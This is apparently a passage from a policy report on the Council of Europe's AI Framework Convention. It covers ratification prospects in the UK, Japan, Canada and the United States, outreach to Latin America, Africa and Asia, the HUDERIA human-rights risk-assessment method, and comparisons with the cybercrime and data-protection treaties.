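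On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must remain in control of AI. The proposal also covers independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. It overlaps with the convention's articles on oversight, transparency and risk, but joining the compact would not count as ratifying the convention. Its advantage is that the G20 includes China and India, which took no part in the Strasbourg negotiations.

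Britain could pursue its new proposal and also ratify the convention, which it has already signed. Ratifying might make the proposal more credible. But *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. If ministers decide that they need new legislation to comply with the convention, ratification would probably have to wait for that legislation.

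### Japan and Canada

Either country could supply only the one missing ratification that need not come from a member state.

Ratification would not necessarily require Japan or Canada to impose strict new rules on companies. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies mainly on voluntary cooperation by business, so Japan would probably choose "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did. Japan's parliament must approve any treaty that requires new legislation. In Canada the cabinet ratifies treaties, usually after giving the House of Commons 21 sitting days to consider them. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, a month before the country signed the convention. The provinces control much of the law on business and civil rights, but the treaty's clause for federal states would ease that problem.

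Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the United States may take years to ratify the AI convention, judging by their record with the cybercrime convention, which they all signed in November 2001. Norway and the United States ratified that treaty in 2006, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in 2011, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015. They could move faster this time because the AI convention does not require the detailed changes to criminal law that the cybercrime convention did.

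### The United States

American ratification is the least likely of the six. A treaty usually needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, after which the president ratifies it. The United States also joins some international agreements with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, or on the president's authority alone where existing law is sufficient. All three routes require the president to act.

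The Biden administration signed the convention four months before it left office. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan that July criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome AI regulation. Trump's administration has nevertheless left the signature in place, and the Dutch database still listed the United States among the signatories in October 2026.

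The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Lawmakers can hold hearings on the convention and pass AI laws that would make it easier to carry out, although Trump could veto those laws. They cannot ratify the treaty themselves, and a president who wanted to ratify it by the usual route would need Republican votes in the Senate. Unless Trump's position changes, ratification will probably have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029.

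## Outreach to Latin America, Africa and Asia

The Framework Convention could enter into force with only European Parties, in which case it would be binding but hardly global. Uruguay is the only one of the 21 signatories from outside Europe and the Council of Europe's long-standing partners (Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States).

No African country has been able to sign the treaty, because countries that did not help draft it must wait until it is in force and then obtain an invitation. The same rule applies to India and Brazil. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped draft the treaty and could have signed at any time since September 2024, so the fact that they have not is more significant.

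### Uruguay and the other Latin American drafters

Uruguay's ambassador to France, Enrique Loedel Soca, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 2 September 2025. The Council of Europe (2025) noted that this was the first signature from Latin America but did not give Uruguay's reasons for signing. The resolution from Uruguay's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) authorising the ambassador to sign is purely procedural. President Luis Lacalle Pou approved the resolution in late February, days before leaving office, and the ambassador signed the convention six months later under a government of the opposing party. The decision therefore seems to have had support across Uruguayan politics.

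The closest thing to an official explanation for Uruguay's early signing is its AI strategy for 2024 to 2030. The *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024* cites the country's participation in the CAI, the committee that negotiated the treaty, as evidence of its commitment to ethics and human rights. It also calls for international AI rules that take account of Latin America's circumstances, and for Uruguay to strengthen its regional leadership. Signing early fits both aims. Uruguay was also the first country outside Europe to join Convention 108, the data protection treaty, in 2013.

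None of the other four has publicly explained why it has not signed. They are not opposed to Council of Europe treaties in general, since Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and Argentina and Mexico have joined Convention 108. Argentina's reasons may be political. Javier Milei became president two months after the country entered the negotiations, and he has promoted Argentina as a lightly regulated home for AI companies. Even so, Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the negotiations, expected an Argentine speaker at a session on the treaty in Riyadh in December 2024, but the online connection failed, according to the captions in IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

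The treaty does not seem to have become the region's main reference point either. In April 2026 the parliament of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, adopted guidelines for national AI laws. Parlamento del MERCOSUR's *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) bases its principles on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which it calls the first universal framework on the subject. It also cites a model law from the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament. It does not mention the Framework Convention, although Argentina and Uruguay, both Mercosur members, helped write it.

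### Events in Africa and Asia

Outreach to Africa began too late to influence the text. On 5 and 6 March 2024, the Council of Europe's AI unit presented its work at an OECD–African Union dialogue in Paris sponsored by the British government. Negotiators agreed on the final text eight days later.

On 11 February 2025 the Council of Europe held a workshop on African engagement in global AI governance at its Paris office, alongside the AI Action Summit. Japan signed the convention in Paris the same day, but African governments had no equivalent step to take. Japan's negotiator, Tetsushi Hirano, had told the Riyadh session two months earlier that the government was speeding up its preparations.

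Later that year Daniel Pap, a legal adviser in the Council of Europe's Digital Development Unit, presented the convention and its risk assessment method at the AI-Forward Summit in Tunis, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Council of Europe Participates in AI-Forward Summit 2025 in Tunis* (2025). Officials, companies, international organisations and academics attended the summit, which ran from 30 November to 4 December. Tunisia is a plausible future Party because it has joined the cybercrime and data protection conventions. But President Kais Saied has jailed many opponents, and any existing Party could block an invitation on human rights grounds. No African government is known to have asked for an invitation since these events.

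In February 2026 Schneider promoted the treaty at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, speaking for Switzerland, the host of the next summit in 2027. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he presented it as a framework for any country, European or not, that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. India has shown no public sign of wanting to join. There is little evidence of comparable events in Latin America in 2026.

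Penninckx's department was responsible for AI, so its staff probably did much of the early work, but Penninckx is not named in the notices of the African events. By mid-2026 Matthias Kloth was head of the Digital Governance and Sport Department, which apparently succeeded Penninckx's department. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that Kloth presented the convention at a high-level roundtable at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva.

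The CAI was in charge of outreach until its mandate ended in 2025. Since January 2026 a new intergovernmental committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), has led the organisation's digital technology work. According to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*, CDNET also oversees how governments implement the main AI instruments. It first met in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

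### HUDERIA as a way in

The Council of Europe can offer HUDERIA to governments that cannot yet join the convention. HUDERIA is a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The CAI adopted it in November 2024, and any government or company can use it without an invitation or a treaty commitment.

A health ministry buying software to decide which patients a hospital treats first could use the method in four stages:

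1. It would examine what the software does, where the hospital will use it and whom it could harm, and decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary.
2. It would consult the people affected, such as patients, nurses and groups whom the software might serve badly.
3. It would judge how serious each possible harm is, how many people it could reach, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it.
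4. It would plan how to prevent or reduce those harms, and how patients could challenge a decision.

The ministry would repeat the exercise when the software or its use changed. Schneider told the Riyadh session that the first HUDERIA document was about 20 pages long and that a more detailed one, with questionnaires, would follow. Digital Watch's summary of a 2025 session with the German negotiator Jasper Finke describes plans for training and shared knowledge libraries so that small companies and municipalities could also use the method.

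The Council of Europe scheduled a session in Geneva for 10 July 2026 to present the treaty and HUDERIA as practical help for developing countries. According to the programme in *Making AI Safe in the Real World* (2026), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the session would start from problems that practitioners in the Global South face when they buy and use AI. Hoda Baraka, who leads Egypt's national AI strategy, was the only government official from a developing country among the listed speakers. The others were a World Bank lawyer, a governance consultant and Schneider.

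The World Bank's presence may be important because the bank could spread HUDERIA well beyond the treaty's members by asking borrowers to use it in projects the bank finances. No such arrangement is known.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, advises the EU to pay for HUDERIA training, pilot projects and regional workshops. This would give officials experience with the risk assessments the convention requires, which could make joining easier later. But a government that already has the method may see little reason to accept the convention's legal duties as well.

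### The cybercrime and data protection precedents

Two of the earlier conventions that Penninckx cited to companies in May 2024, on data protection and cybercrime, have Parties on several continents. In Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights*, Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, says the data protection convention has 55 Parties and the cybercrime convention has 70, but the cybercrime convention had around 80 by 2025.

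The 55 Parties to Convention 108 include all 46 Council of Europe member states and Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022. The eight Parties outside Europe are Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay in Latin America, and Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia in Africa; none is in Asia. The convention opened for signature in 1981 and had no Party outside Europe until Uruguay joined in 2013.

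The cybercrime convention has spread much further. Its Parties include Brazil, Chile and Colombia in Latin America, Ghana and Nigeria in Africa, and Japan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka in Asia. But it also grew slowly at first. It opened in 2001, and ten years later the United States was still the only Party from outside the Council of Europe. Chile became the first South American Party in 2017. By that standard, it is too early to call the AI treaty's outreach a failure.

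The reasons for the growth apply less to the AI convention. Police need evidence held in other countries, and the cybercrime convention obliges its Parties to preserve data on request and keep a contact point open day and night, so each new Party makes membership more useful to the rest. Governments also have a practical reason to join Convention 108, because the EU considers membership when it decides whether personal data can flow freely to a country. The AI convention offers a place in the Conference of the Parties and a chance to exchange experience, but Kenya, for example, would gain little in practice from Peru's decision to join.

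American support may also be weaker this time. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention and encouraged other countries to join it, but is unlikely to ratify the AI treaty soon. Hoxtell warns that other states may follow its example and stay out.

There are still reasons to expect faster growth. David Fairchild, a Canadian negotiator, told the Riyadh session that most states had no AI legislation, so the treaty could give them a starting point. He reported strong interest from the Americas and growing interest from Asia after the negotiations ended. Schneider spoke of contacts with several countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but neither man named the countries. Two years later, interest in the Americas had led only Canada and Uruguay to sign.

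### The missing countries and the United Nations alternative

China, India and most developing countries did not take part in the negotiations. Hoxtell attributes this to the fact that they were neither members nor observers of the Council of Europe. This explanation is incomplete, since Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay took part without being observer states. India could perhaps have applied as they did, but China had little reason to expect a welcome, given that the Council appealed for "like-minded" countries.

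An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, shortly after the treaty opened for signature described Asia as "notably absent". According to the article, the treaty would expose a divide between Western democracies and countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, and developing countries were unlikely to gain more influence over technology rules. Japan has since signed, but Australia, which the article urged to sign early, has not.

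Countries that join later have to accept a text that others wrote. In Riyadh, Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked whether the treaty could be adjusted for them. Fairchild acknowledged it was too late to change the text, but said newcomers could help review the treaty through the Conference of the Parties. Fairchild also suggested the Caribbean Community itself might sign, although the accession clause covers only states.

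Countries excluded from drafting a treaty may stay out of it for a long time. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention for more than two decades, partly because it had no role in writing it. Although the convention was successful, Russia also rejected it and led a campaign for a rival United Nations treaty on cybercrime, which has a stronger claim to be universal. The General Assembly adopted that treaty in December 2024.

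United Nations initiatives on AI already involve more countries than the Council of Europe's convention. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and more than 120 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in March 2024. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. None of these creates binding duties on AI, and a UN treaty that did would need the agreement of governments with very different views of human rights.

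The negotiators argued for starting with a willing group largely because of that difficulty. "It's not the UN", Fairchild conceded in Riyadh, but Canada had tried to bring in as many states from as many regions as possible. Fairchild contrasted the treaty's binding obligations with the looser norms under discussion elsewhere. Allison Peters of the US State Department pointed out that countries at the United Nations were still arguing about how human rights law applies to new technologies. Peters said a baseline shared among democracies would help them in those debates.

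Peters also called the baseline "global in context" and applicable to every country at the meeting. That goes too far, because a group of democracies cannot make the rules they agree on for themselves apply to China.

Schneider made a more modest case in Delhi. He argued that no single institution or instrument could govern AI, just as none governs engines. Aviation rules are similar worldwide, for example, while countries regulate cars differently. On this view, the treaty does not have to compete with the United Nations, and its members' laws only have to be compatible with one another. This is a good argument for having the treaty, but it does not depend on any country in Africa or mainland Asia joining.
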